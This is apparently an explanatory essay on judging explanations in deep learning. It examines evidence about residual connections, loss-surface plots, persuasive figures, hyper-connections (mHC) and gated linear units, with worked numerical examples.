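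Another control had the paired rectifiers but ordinary starting weights. It also got worse with depth, so the pairs alone were not responsible. But the successful network also started from *orthogonal* weights, which preserve the length of a signal as it passes through a layer, and the control did not, so the experiment changed two things at once. The theory covers only the start of training, and Balduzzi and colleagues call the effect of shattering on the rest of training an important open problem.

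### Whether the explanations compete

The mathematics of short paths and shattered gradients overlaps. Without normalization, the covariance between two inputs' gradients after L modules is

(1 + ½)ᴸ = Σ C(L, k) · (½)ᵏ,

and each term of the sum covers the paths that go through k modules. A path through 2 modules keeps a quarter of the agreement between two inputs, and a path through 20 keeps about a millionth. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the short paths that Veit and colleagues described. He and colleagues' small changes fit too, since short paths matter more when each module does less. In a residual network, these are largely the same fact described at different levels.

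The explanations differ on what a network needs to train well. The network that started out linear had no residual connections, so all its paths were full length, and its layers did not start out passing their input along nearly unchanged. If it trained well anyway, neither short paths nor small changes to the input are necessary. Like a residual network, it started with gradients that were similar across inputs. This suggests that similar gradients are the more general cause, and that residual connections produce them through short paths. The network's orthogonal weights might also explain the result, and adding them to the control could settle the question.

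### How to draw a loss surface

The best-known explanation of residual connections is a pair of pictures in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017). They show the loss of a 56-layer network, which looks like a landscape of jagged peaks without residual connections and a smooth bowl with them.

The residual version has about 850,000 parameters, so its loss surface has 850,000 horizontal dimensions. Li and colleagues drew a two-dimensional slice of it. They took the trained weights θ*, chose two random directions δ and η, and calculated

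f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη)

for many values of α and β. The centre of the picture is the trained network, and the height at every other point is the loss after moving the weights that far in the two directions.

The slice depends on the scale of the weights, which can change without affecting what the network computes. Multiplying a rectifier's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 gives the same function. For example, suppose a network with two weights computes w₂·ρ(w₁x), where ρ is the rectifier, the correct output for x = 1 is 1, and the loss is the squared error.

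| w₁ and w₂ | Output | Loss after adding 0.5 to w₁ | Loss after adding 0.5 to w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.0025 | 25 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, but the second looks a hundred times flatter than the first in a plot along w₁ and a hundred times steeper in a plot along w₂.

Li and colleagues correct for this by scaling the random directions. They group the weights that produce one output of a layer into a filter, and give each filter's part of the random direction the same length as the filter. In the example, this would change each weight by a fixed proportion instead of a fixed amount. Increasing either weight by half gives a loss of 0.25 in both networks.

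Li and colleagues show why the correction matters with a nine-layer VGG network trained on small or large batches. Without it, the small-batch solution looked flat and the large-batch one sharp. Adding weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, reversed the pictures, although the small-batch network did better on new images both times. With the correction, the solutions that did better on new images also looked flatter. They cite this agreement both as a reason to trust the correction and as evidence that the shape of the surface affects performance on new data. The same correlation can't support both claims, because a method chosen for showing that flat solutions do well will tend to show it.

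### Steep directions that a slice can miss

Scaling does not solve the problem of viewing so many dimensions through two. Suppose that a network has a million parameters, that its loss has a curvature of 100 in 10 directions, and that it is flat in all the others. Along a direction v of length one, the curvature is

λ₁v₁² + λ₂v₂² + … ,

where the λs are the curvatures in the separate directions. For a random v, each v² averages one millionth. The average curvature in the picture is therefore 10 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.001. Since training diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, the picture suggests that any rate up to 2,000 would be safe. The real limit is 0.02.

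For the same reason, a surface can look like a bowl in the slice while curving downward in some directions, because the bowl shape only means that the average curvature is positive. Li and colleagues point this out, and they checked for it by calculating the largest and the most negative curvature at each point of their plots and mapping the ratio between them. Where the surface looked like a bowl, the negative curvature was negligible. This check works well for hidden downward curvature, but it would not have detected the ten steep directions in the example, where nothing curves downward and the ratio is zero.

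The jagged picture is better evidence than the smooth one, because a surface that curves downward in a slice must also do so in the full space. In Li and colleagues' pictures of networks without residual connections, the surface was smooth at 20 layers, jagged at 56 and more jagged at 110. With residual connections, it stayed smooth at all three depths. Making the layers wider also removed the jaggedness, even without residual connections.

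The networks in the two famous pictures differ in learning rate as well as architecture. The residual network was trained at an initial rate of 0.1, while the 56-layer plain network needed 0.01. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that a lower rate alone can leave training in a steeper region, so the learning rate may explain some of the difference near the centre of the pictures. It is less likely to explain the jagged peaks further out.

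Li and colleagues suggest that the shape of the loss surface might affect training by determining whether it starts in a smooth region. A network with random weights typically starts with a loss below 2.5. In the residual networks, the smooth region extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so training probably starts inside it. In deep plain networks, the smooth region ends at a lower loss, and training may start among the peaks, where they suggest gradients shatter. They support this by reporting that a 156-layer plain network failed to train even at very low learning rates. But each picture shows a slice centred on a trained network, and the random starting weights lie outside that slice. The loss surface around those weights could look quite different from the parts of the picture with the same loss.

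The pictures also leave out the path that training took from the initial weights to the final ones. When Li and colleagues plotted this path along random directions, they saw almost none of its movement. Two directions chosen to follow the path captured between 40 and 90 percent of the variation. The famous pictures therefore show the loss around the final weights in directions that training barely used. Santurkar and colleagues' measurements of batch normalization are less striking to look at, but they are closer to what training encounters because they followed the gradient at each step.

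The smoothness explanation could still be true, but the pictures alone are far from enough to establish it. *LossPlot* (2021), which presents a tool for viewing loss surfaces, describes an imaginary user who doesn't understand why residual connections improved her network. She plots the surface with and without them, sees that it is smoother with them, and concludes that this explains the improvement. Her plots show only that the two occur together.

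### Boxes and arrows

Most papers that introduce a modification include a diagram of the architecture. A diagram can show accurately how the parts connect, but it usually gives little idea of how much computation they need. Kaiming He and colleagues drew their 34-layer network beside the 19-layer VGG-19. Theirs has the longer column of boxes, yet it needs only 18 percent as much computation, 3.6 billion operations per image instead of 19.6 billion. They printed both numbers in the caption. Without them, a reader could easily assume that the longer network needs more computation.

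Arrows in diagrams can be just as misleading. In the modules of He and colleagues' deepest networks, the residual connection copies its input, which adds no parameters and almost no computation. Replacing the copy with a learned matrix would double the module's parameters and computation, but the diagram would still have an arrow in the same place. Someone comparing the two diagrams could credit the new connection for a gain that came from the extra parameters.

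Two correct diagrams of the same network can also suggest opposite explanations. Veit and colleagues drew a three-module network both as a chain, which looks like one deep network, and as eight branching paths, which look like an ensemble of networks. Both diagrams represent the same equations, so only experiments such as the deletions could give a reason to prefer one explanation.

Labels in a diagram can add claims that the wiring doesn't contain. HRM's diagram, for example, labels one module high-level and another low-level, which suggested a division of labour that later experiments did not support. Neutral labels such as "module A" would have described the same calculation. Readers may also find a label satisfying in itself. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people preferred explanations that named the phenomenon, even when the name added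 nothing.

Papers often follow the diagram with an example, such as a map of one attention head's weights on one sentence. Suppose 1 percent of heads happen to show the pattern an explanation predicts. A model with 400 heads would then contain about four of them, and any one would be enough for the figure. The example shows that the pattern can occur, but readers need to know how many heads show it to judge whether it is typical.

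### A graph of prime numbers

A bad explanation can come with measured data and careful plots. Jeffares and van der Schaar plotted their satirical prime-number theory of double descent and grokking in a figure that looks like serious evidence. It shows averages over ten random seeds and the spread between them. In the accompanying text, they also describe a process by which "hidden arithmetic symmetries" in the data make training favour prime-valued weights.

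The curves match because neither 0 nor 1 is prime. In the grokking example, the weights start close to zero, so nearly all of them round to 0. A weight has to grow to about 1.5 before it rounds to 2, the smallest prime. The weights grow during training, and the number of primes rises along with performance on new data. In the double descent example, the networks get larger from left to right, and a larger network has more parameters that could be prime.

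The number of weights above 1.5 would presumably have fitted about as well, and so might many other quantities that increase with weight size. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that people might not learn much about other networks even from an explanation based on weight size.

The rescaling that distorts loss surfaces also refutes the prime-number theory, at least in networks with rectifiers. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 changes which weights round to primes but leaves every prediction the same, so performance can't depend on the number of primes. This test requires no training, and it would work against any proposed cause that can change without changing the network's function.

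### Whether irrelevant details persuade people

Psychologists have tested whether irrelevant scientific detail makes explanations more convincing. The best-known experiments are by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008). *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes them and reproduces one item, about the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which adds nothing to either explanation.

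All three groups rated good explanations higher than bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when the neuroscience was added.

This result has largely held up. Väth and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 430 people, and the neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. Unlike the original experimenters, they found no clear sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. In their separate classroom experiment, 887 students gave the highest ratings to the good explanation without neuroscience. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that people were more satisfied with longer explanations and, independently,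 with ones that included neuroscience.

The evidence about pictures is much weaker. *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) reported that readers rated the reasoning in articles about brain research more highly when the text appeared with a brain image than with a bar graph or no image. Other authors cited the result widely and often exaggerated it.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the experiment that had shown the largest effect. Participants read a news article about using brain scans to detect criminals, with or without a picture of a brain, and rated their agreement with its conclusion from 1 to 4. In the original experiment, the picture had raised agreement by 0.26 points. Michael and colleagues ran ten replications with 1,971 people in total. Combined with the original data, these gave an effect of 0.07 points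 (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). They also repeated the experiment on written neuroscience five times and found a combined effect of 0.40 points on a seven-point scale.

The brain images may have failed to persuade readers because the article already contained neuroscience, or because a brain scan means little to someone who can't interpret it. Michael and colleagues suggested both possibilities but did not test them. Either way, the idea that brain images are especially persuasive was itself an attractive explanation, and it spread faster than evidence for it accumulated.

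These experiments are only indirect evidence about machine learning, because none of them tested researchers reading about neural networks, and an architecture diagram contains information that a decorative brain scan does not. Still, the results suggest that the words around a figure, such as an impressive label or a reference to the brain, deserve more suspicion than the figure itself. Mathematics may have a similar effect. Michael and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which adding a meaningless equation improved people's opinion of research abstracts. This is close to what Lipton and Steinhardt called mathiness.

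### When a figure counts as evidence

A figure supports an explanation if it would probably have looked different had the explanation been false. Balduzzi and colleagues' plot of accuracy against depth meets this standard fairly well. If shattered gradients had not mattered, the network that started out linear could have lost accuracy with depth, as the other plain networks did. Veit and colleagues' deletion plot includes every module, so readers can see the exceptions. The plot is good evidence that the finished network tolerates deletions, but not that this tolerance is why it trained well.

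The prime-number figure shows that real measurements, repeated runs and error bars are not enough to support an explanation. It has all three, but it lacks a rival quantity plotted on the same axes and a test in which the number of primes changes while everything else stays the same. An architecture diagram contains no measurements, so it can be used to state an explanation but not to support it, even if the caption lists parameter counts.

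The loss-surface pictures would be more convincing if researchers trained both networks at the same learning rate, or at several, and repeated the slices with different seeds and random directions. They could also print the largest curvature beside each plot, to reveal steep directions that the slice misses, and add slices along the path of training from the random starting weights. To test whether smoothness causes the gain, they would also need a plain network that is smooth for some other reason. Li and colleagues' wide networks are one candidate, and Balduzzi and colleagues' linear start may provide another. If smoothness is the cause, residual connections should help much less in training networks that are already smooth.

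## Hyper-connections: when several parts can each produce the gain

In an ordinary transformer, each token has one running list of activations, called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. Hyper-connections, which Defa Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, replace it with several parallel streams and let the network learn how its layers use them. In December 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a constrained version called mHC, with explanations of why the constraint makes training stable and why several streams lower the loss. Later experiments mostly support the explanation of stability but not the explanation of the lower loss, and they suggest that no single part of the original design is responsible for the lower loss.

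### Several streams in place of one

Each token has n streams, usually four, and each stream is as long as the original list of activations. If the rows of X hold the streams before a layer, the layer replaces them with

X′ = M·X + wᵀ·F(r·X),

where F is an attention or feed-forward layer. The *read gate* r has one weight per stream and combines the streams into a single input for the layer. The *write gate* w also has one weight per stream, and sets how much of the layer's output goes to each. The *mixing matrix* M, which has n rows and n columns, recombines the streams as they bypass the layer. With a single stream and r, w and M all equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual connection, x + F(x).

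Suppose two streams each hold a single number, 4 and 2. A read gate of (0.5, 0.5) gives the layer an input of 3. A mixing matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) turns the streams into 3.8 and 2.2. If the layer outputs 1, a write gate of (1, 0.5) adds 1 to the first stream and 0.5 to the second, which makes them 4.8 and 2.7.

The network computes the gates and the mixing matrix for each token from that token's activations and some learned constants. The layer's input is no wider than before, so the extra streams add very little arithmetic. Moving them in and out of memory takes longer, and DeepSeek's optimized version of mHC with four streams adds 6.7 percent to training time.

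### Why free mixing makes training unstable

In an ordinary residual network, the activations that enter the first layer also reach the last one unchanged, with the outputs of the layers in between added to them. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that this unchanged path keeps training stable and that hyper-connections destroy it. With hyper-connections, these activations pass through a mixing matrix at every layer, so they reach the last layer multiplied by the product of all the matrices.

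Small deviations compound quickly in such a product. If both streams hold the same value and every mixing matrix has rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), each layer multiplies the streams by 1.1, and after 60 layers they are about 304 times larger. With 0.8 in place of the 1s, each layer multiplies the streams by 0.9, and after 60 layers about 0.2 percent of the signal is left. Gradients pass back through the same matrices, so they grow or shrink too.

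mHC keeps the mixing but requires every entry of the matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. A matrix of this kind is called *doubly stochastic*. If A and B both meet the conditions, so does their product. Writing **1** for a column of ones, the condition on the rows of A is A**1** = **1**, and

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**) = A**1** = **1**.

The same argument works for the columns, and multiplying and adding non-negative numbers can't produce a negative one. For example, applying the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) twice is the same as applying one with rows (0.82, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.82). However many layers there are, each stream carries forward a weighted average of the original streams, which can't be larger than the largest of them. The column condition also preserves the total, which is why 3.8 and 2.2 in the example above still add up to 6.

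The ban on negative entries is necessary. A matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has the right row and column sums, but it turns stream values of 4 and 2 into 6 and 0. If every layer applied this matrix, the difference between the streams would triple each time.

mHC constructs these matrices with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which makes every entry positive and then alternately divides the columns and the rows by their sums. Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds, so the result is only approximately doubly stochastic.

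They tested the explanation on models with 27 billion parameters by measuring how much the product of the mixing matrices could amplify a signal or a gradient. The maximum amplification was nearly 3,000 times with free mixing and about 1.6 times with mHC. The free-mixing model's loss jumped around step 12,000, when its gradients became unstable. The mHC model trained smoothly and finished with a loss 0.021 below the ordinary network's.

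This comes close to an intervention on the proposed cause, although mHC also changes how the network calculates its gates. Despite the instability, the free-mixing model at this size still beat the ordinary one on all eight benchmarks, and mHC beat the free-mixing model on seven.

Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, found the same contrast in a model with 0.75 billion parameters, where gradients were unstable with free mixing and stable with mHC. They also trained three models with orthogonal mixing matrices, which preserve the signal's overall length but not its total across streams. In all three, gradients stayed large and kept oscillating. Preventing growth is apparently not enough, and preserving the total seems to matter too. This fits the explanation of Xie and colleagues, who stressed that an unchanged path conserves the average across streams.

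DeepSeek then used mHC in DeepSeek-V4, whose two models have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, but training was still unstable, with sudden jumps in loss. DeepSeek (2026) traced the jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many feed-forward layers and send each token to a few of them. DeepSeek stopped the jumps by limiting the size of certain activations and by using slightly older weights to choose each token's feed-forward layers, but acknowledged that it did not fully understand why these measures worked. The jumps do not contradict the explanation of mHC, because the constraint limits what the mixing does to a signal, not what the layers add to it.

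Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, deliberately provoked instability by training models with 230 billion parameters at ten times the usual learning rate. With mHC, the size of the gradient spiked to about 1.9 million. Training stayed stable when M was fixed to the identity matrix, which leaves every stream unchanged. In one event they captured, the instability began in a feed-forward layer, which turned an input with a typical size of 0.29 into an output of about 23,000. In another case, 20 rounds of Sinkhorn–Knopp had left row sums of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the mixing enlarged already huge values by another 38 percent.

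These results show a weakness in mHC but support the reasoning behind it, since the network with an exactly unchanged path was more stable than the one that only approximated such a path. They also raise the question of why mHC mixes the streams at all.

### Training without the mixing

Xie and colleagues had considered fixing M to the identity matrix but rejected it because the streams could then not exchange information, and they thought this exchange was critical to the benefit of having several streams. Their evidence was an ablation that started with fixed gates and no mixing, then added the learned parts one at a time. Free mixing lowered the loss by 0.022, the read gate by another 0.003 and the write gate by another 0.002, so mixing seemed to produce 81 percent of the gain. But they did not report results for a network with learned gates and no mixing. Streams in such a network can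 still exchange information, because a layer can read from one stream and write to another.

Zhang and colleagues trained that network along with the other combinations. Their models have 15 billion parameters, and each token uses about 1 billion of them.

| Mixing | Loss with fixed gates | Loss with learned gates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.678 (ordinary residual network) | 1.660 |
| Constrained, as in mHC | 1.678 | 1.659 |
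| Free | 1.660 | 1.657 |

The original hyper-connections, which have free mixing but simpler gates, scored 1.660.

mHC lowers the loss from 1.678 to 1.659, a gain of 0.019. Without any mixing, the gain is 0.018, about 95 percent as much. Because the losses are rounded to three decimal places, the true share could be from 89 to 100 percent.

Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the remaining 0.001 could easily be seed noise. The figures given earlier for models with 223 million and 300 million parameters were about 0.005 and 0.008. Even at 0.005, the difference between two runs of the same network would have a standard deviation of 0.007. Noise may well be lower in these larger models, but other results also give no sign of a benefit from constrained mixing:

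- With 30 billion parameters, the ordinary network's loss was 1.579, and it was 1.561 both with mHC and without mixing.
- The average benchmark score was slightly higher without mixing at 15 billion parameters (55.4 compared with 55.0), and slightly higher with mHC at 30 billion (62.9 compared with 62.8).
- In the three smaller models that Liu and colleagues trained, mHC averaged 46.1, 49.4 and 49.5 percent on eight benchmarks, and the same networks without mixing averaged 46.6, 49.3 and 49.5.

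A different kind of experiment also provides evidence for the gates. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) trained text-search models in which some streams learned to match exact words and others to match meanings. With two streams, this specialization gave an average search score of 0.449, compared with 0.431 when both streams were trained for both tasks. The benefit remained when they fixed the mixing matrix to the identity.

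### Two ways to the same gain

The bottom row of the table is harder to interpret because free mixing with fixed gates also reached 1.660. Either learned gates or free mixing alone can therefore produce almost the whole gain.

This is a serious problem for ablation. Removing either the mixing or the learned gates from the network with both parts raises the loss by only 0.003, but removing both raises it by 0.021. Either part alone provides most of the gain, so a researcher who removed only one at a time would conclude that neither matters much.

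Adding parts one at a time gives a different but equally misleading answer. If free mixing comes first, as it did in DeepSeek's ablation, it gets credit for 0.018 of the gain and the gates for 0.003. If the gates come first, the credit is reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each part half, but this is only a convention. No single component is responsible for the gain in hyper-connections with free mixing, but in mHC the learned gates are, because constrained mixing achieves nothing without them.

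Zhang and colleagues suggest why gates and free mixing can replace each other. Layer k's output reaches a later layer j multiplied by

c = rⱼ · Mⱼ₋₁ ⋯ Mₖ₊₁ · wₖ,

where wₖ is layer k's write gate, rⱼ is layer j's read gate, and the Ms are the mixing matrices of the layers in between. In an ordinary residual network, c is always 1, so every earlier output counts equally. Without mixing, c is simply the write gate multiplied by the read gate, and the network can learn it through the gates. With fixed gates, it can learn c through free mixing instead.

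This is a post hoc explanation, but the formula also accounts for results it was not introduced to explain. The fixed read gate averages the four streams, and the fixed write gate adds the full output to each. With both gates fixed, constrained mixing always gives c = 1, because the rows and columns of the mixing matrix each sum to one. The network is then equivalent to an ordinary residual network, and it has the same loss, 1.678.

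Zhang and colleagues also fixed one gate at a time, with no mixing. When they fixed the write gate, c depended only on the reading layer, so all the earlier outputs had the same weight. The normalization layer at the start of F cancels this common factor, which makes the network equivalent to an ordinary one, and the loss was again 1.678. When they fixed the read gate, c depended only on the writing layer, and the loss was 1.676. The gain therefore seems to require weights that depend on both layers. If so, a single-stream network that learned the same weights directly should achieve most of the gain, a new prediction that could be tested.

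Three mathematically equivalent versions of the network all scored 1.678, which incidentally gives an estimate of seed noise. If the noise were 0.005, three independent runs would agree this closely less than 1 percent of the time. The noise is probably much smaller, unless the runs shared starting weights and data order. The gain of 0.018 therefore looks too large to be noise, but a difference of 0.001 between single runs is still too small to interpret.

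When there are no mixing matrices, the formula also lets a computer calculate each layer's input from the values of c and the earlier outputs, without updating all four streams every time. Zhang and colleagues did this and calculated the gates for four layers at once, which reduced the extra training time from about 7 percent to 2.4 percent in the widest models they timed, with no change in the loss.

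### Whether better mixing could help

With learned gates, free mixing did slightly better than no mixing (1.657 compared with 1.660). Mixing may therefore have some value that mHC's constraint removes.

Liu and colleagues found that the mixing matrices in trained mHC models had stayed close to the identity, with the largest entry in a typical row between 0.90 and 1. They suggest that training leads to little mixing because constrained mixing makes the streams more alike. In the two-stream example, applying the matrix once reduces the difference between the streams from 2 to 1.6, and applying it ten times would reduce it to about 0.2 if the layers added nothing.

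They therefore allowed negative entries but kept the row and column sums at one and limited how much the matrix could amplify any signal. This lets a network mix its streams without having to erase their differences. Compared with no mixing, their version did better in 19 of 24 comparisons (eight benchmarks for each of three models), tied in two and did worse in three. The average improvements for the three models were 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1 points. They report no repeated runs, and on one benchmark every model scored about 25 percent, the same as guessing. These results are still the best evidence that mixing can help, but they do not show that mHC's gain comes from its mixing.

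The matrices may instead stay near the identity because they start there. In these experiments, the entries that connect different streams begin at about e⁻⁸, or 0.0003, and the algorithm may pass on too little of the gradient to change them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* that we can't tell from a finished model whether mixing wouldn't have helped or the model never learned to do it.

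### What trained models do with their streams

Zhao and colleagues studied the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, which has 43 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. A typical part put most of its reading and writing weight on about two of the four streams. The favoured streams changed with depth, so no stream was useless throughout. Perplexity rose by at most 2.7 percent when they kept only the three largest weights for each token, and by 12 to 14 percent when they kept two.

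They also replaced the mixing matrices with the identity in the finished model. Doing this in the last 21 layers raised perplexity by only 1.9 percent, but doing it in the first 22 raised perplexity by 41 percent. That 41 percent increase corresponds to a 0.35 increase in loss, hundreds of times the 0.001 difference in loss between the 15-billion-parameter models with and without constrained mixing.

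Zhang and colleagues trained a network without mixing from the start, so its other weights could develop to suit. Zhao and colleagues instead removed mixing from a network whose other weights had adapted to it, so the rise of 41 percent doesn't show that a model trained without mixing would be worse. Replacing each of the early matrices with its average over many tokens raised perplexity by just 0.2 percent, so these matrices didn't need to respond to individual tokens.

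There is no comparison at the scale of DeepSeek-V4 between two models that differ only in whether they train with mixing. Tencent's Hy4-preview model uses four streams without mixing, but this shows only that a model with the simpler design is practical.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, looked for redundancy between the streams themselves. They trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters and borrowed a method from genetics, in which researchers disable a gene and then see whether restoring it, or supplying a substitute, brings back the lost function. At a given layer, they set two of the four streams to zero and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. They then restored one stream and calculated

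recovery = 1 − (change with one stream missing) / (change with both missing).

If removing both streams changes the predictions by 2.0 and restoring one reduces this to 0.5, the recovery is 75 percent. The procedure compares removing one stream with removing both. The same kind of comparison revealed the redundancy between gates and free mixing.

| Pair of streams | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
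|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, because restoring either one recovers much of the performance lost when both are removed. Similar activations do not guarantee that two streams are interchangeable, since restoring stream 3 helps considerably more than restoring stream 1, which contains similar activations.

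The evidence for redundancy is weaker than these percentages suggest. Across all the pairs, restoring one stream recovered between 58 and 84 percent, so streams 0 and 2 do not stand out by much. Peng and colleagues also measure change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small disturbance. If two streams each supplied half of the same signal, restoring one would halve the disturbance and reduce the divergence to a quarter, giving a recovery of 75 percent even though the model needed both. This calculation is only a rough guide, because setting a stream to zero is not a small disturbance, but it gives almost the same figures as the pair they call redundant.

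## Gated linear units: six years without an explanation, then two

Gates, which set how much a hyper-connection reads and writes, also appear inside the feed-forward layers of most current language models. Noam Shazeer tested them there in 2020 and found that they lowered the loss, but offered no explanation. In 2026, two papers proposed explanations, one based on the functions a gated layer can represent and the other on how fast it learns. Both could be true, and finding an experiment that distinguishes between them takes some care.

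### Multiplying two projections

An ordinary feed-forward layer takes a token's activations x and computes

φ(xW₁)W₂,

where W₁ produces the hidden activations, φ is a simple function such as ReLU, and W₂ turns the result back into a list as long as x. A *gated linear unit*, or GLU, has a third matrix V and computes

(φ(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂,

where ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The factor φ(xW) is the gate. Suppose that φ is ReLU and that a hidden unit has a gate score of 2 and a value of −3. The unit passes on −6. If the gate score were −2, the gate would be closed and the unit would pass on 0.

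The original GLU, from 2016, used the sigmoid as its gate. SwiGLU uses the Swish function, z·σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid. Swish is close to 0 when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. GEGLU uses GELU, a function with a similar shape, and ReGLU uses ReLU. The *bilinear* variant has no activation function and multiplies xW by xV.

A third matrix would make the layer 50% larger, so Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, cut the number of hidden units by a third. The ordinary layer had 3,072 hidden units and the gated layer had 2,048, so both had about 4.7 million parameters (2 × 768 × 3,072 = 3 × 768 × 2,048). The table shows the loss on filling in missing stretches of text.

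| Feed-forward layer | Loss on held-out text | Gain over ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | – |
| GELU, no gate | 1.679 | −0.002 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 | −0.006 |
| GLU (sigmoid gate) | 1.663 | 0.014 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 0.029 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 0.032 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 0.041 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | 0.044 |

Each figure comes from one full run. Shazeer also trained every design four times for an eighth as long, and the standard deviations were between 0.003 and 0.010, so the larger gains are unlikely to be random variation between runs. On a set of language understanding tests, the average score rose from 72.8 with ReLU to 74.6 with SwiGLU, though these results were noisier.

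The table works as an ablation. GELU and Swish give no improvement without a gate, so the gain does not come from the smoother activation function. The bilinear variant achieves two thirds of GEGLU's gain through multiplication alone.

Shazeer offered no explanation, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". By Lipton and Steinhardt's standard, this was better than giving an untested reason. The lack of an explanation also did not hurt SwiGLU, which did well in Narang and colleagues' comparison and became the usual choice in open language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

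### Pieces of parabolas

Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, starts from the multiplication. When a ReLU gate is open, a unit with a single input x contributes a multiple of

(Gx + g)(Ux + u) = GU·x² + (Gu + gU)·x + gu,

which is a piece of a parabola. An open unit in an ordinary layer contributes a straight line.

Suppose that a layer has to reproduce a smooth curve f(x) between 0 and 1. Its n units switch on one after another, at points a distance h = 1/n apart, so each stretch of the curve has one more active unit than the stretch before it. In an ordinary layer, the new unit provides one free number, the change of slope, and this is enough to make the output meet f at the end of the stretch. In between, the straight line misses the curvature. At a distance x into the stretch the error is about

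f″ · x(h − x)/2,

where f″ is the second derivative of f. Its root mean square is f″·h²/√120.

In a gated layer, each new unit provides two free numbers. One makes the output meet f at the end of the stretch and the other matches the curvature, so what remains depends on the third derivative:

f‴ · x(h² − x²)/6,

with a root mean square of f‴·h³/√472.5. Doubling the number of units halves h, which divides the ordinary layer's error by 4 and the gated layer's by 8.

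The gated layer keeps this advantage when both layers have the same number of parameters. With one input and one output, an ordinary unit has 3 parameters and a gated one has 5, so 151 parameters (including one for the output) are enough for 50 ordinary units or 30 gated ones. If both derivatives equal 1, the error is about 0.000037 for the ordinary layer and 0.0000017 for the gated layer, which makes the gated layer 21 times more accurate.

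Queiruga tested this by fitting networks with 1 to 50 units to the curve 1/(1 + cos²πx). If error falls as the cube of network size, it forms a line with a slope of −3 on logarithmic axes. The measured slopes were −3.08 for the gated network and −2.13 for the ordinary one. Queiruga started the networks with evenly spaced switching points and trained them with Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as gradients. Language models are not trained this way, so the result confirms what the layers can represent but not that ordinary training would find those representations.

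Queiruga then used the theory to design a new layer, the Gated Quadratic Unit, which multiplies three projections instead of two and so produces cubic pieces. The new unit improved faster than the gated layer, which is a successful novel prediction. The improvement was smaller than hoped, with a measured slope of −3.55 instead of −4, but Queiruga had derived no construction for the cubic case and calls −4 a "gut instinct hypothesis".

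With more inputs, the units have to cover more dimensions. Halving the distance between switching points takes 4 times as many pieces with two inputs and 32 times as many with five. The slopes should therefore flatten to −2/k and −3/k for k inputs, but their ratio should stay at 1.5.

| Problem | Inputs | Ordinary slope | Gated slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + cos²πx) | 1 | −2.13 | −3.08 | 1.4 |
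| sin(4x)·sin(4y) | 2 | −0.91 | −1.55 | 1.7 |
| Friedman 1 (artificial) | 5 | −0.55 | −1.00 | 1.8 |
| Friedman 2 (artificial) | 4 | −0.75 | −1.12 | 1.5 |
| Friedman 3 (artificial) | 4 | −0.31 | −0.56 | 1.8 |
| Noise from aircraft wings | 5 | −0.25 | −0.39 | 1.6 |
| California house prices | 8 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 1.0 |

The ratio matches the theory better than the individual slopes do, except in the last row. On house prices, gating had no advantage, and both slopes were much shallower than the theory gives for eight inputs. Queiruga notes that the argument requires a smooth target. House prices may not be a smooth function of the eight measurements, or most of the error may be noise that no layer could remove.

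A language model's feed-forward layer has far more than eight inputs. If the same rule held for the 768 inputs in Shazeer's experiment, doubling the hidden width would reduce the error by 0.27 percent with gating and 0.18 percent without it. The effect could be large only if the activations mostly varied along a few directions.

The bilinear variant is also hard for the derivation to explain. It has no activation function and therefore no switching points. With one input, any number of bilinear units add up to a single parabola, so adding units would not reduce the error at all. Yet this variant produced two thirds of the gain on text. Multiplication clearly matters, as the "x^2" in the title suggests, but the derivation explains its value through piecewise curves, which the bilinear layer cannot make.

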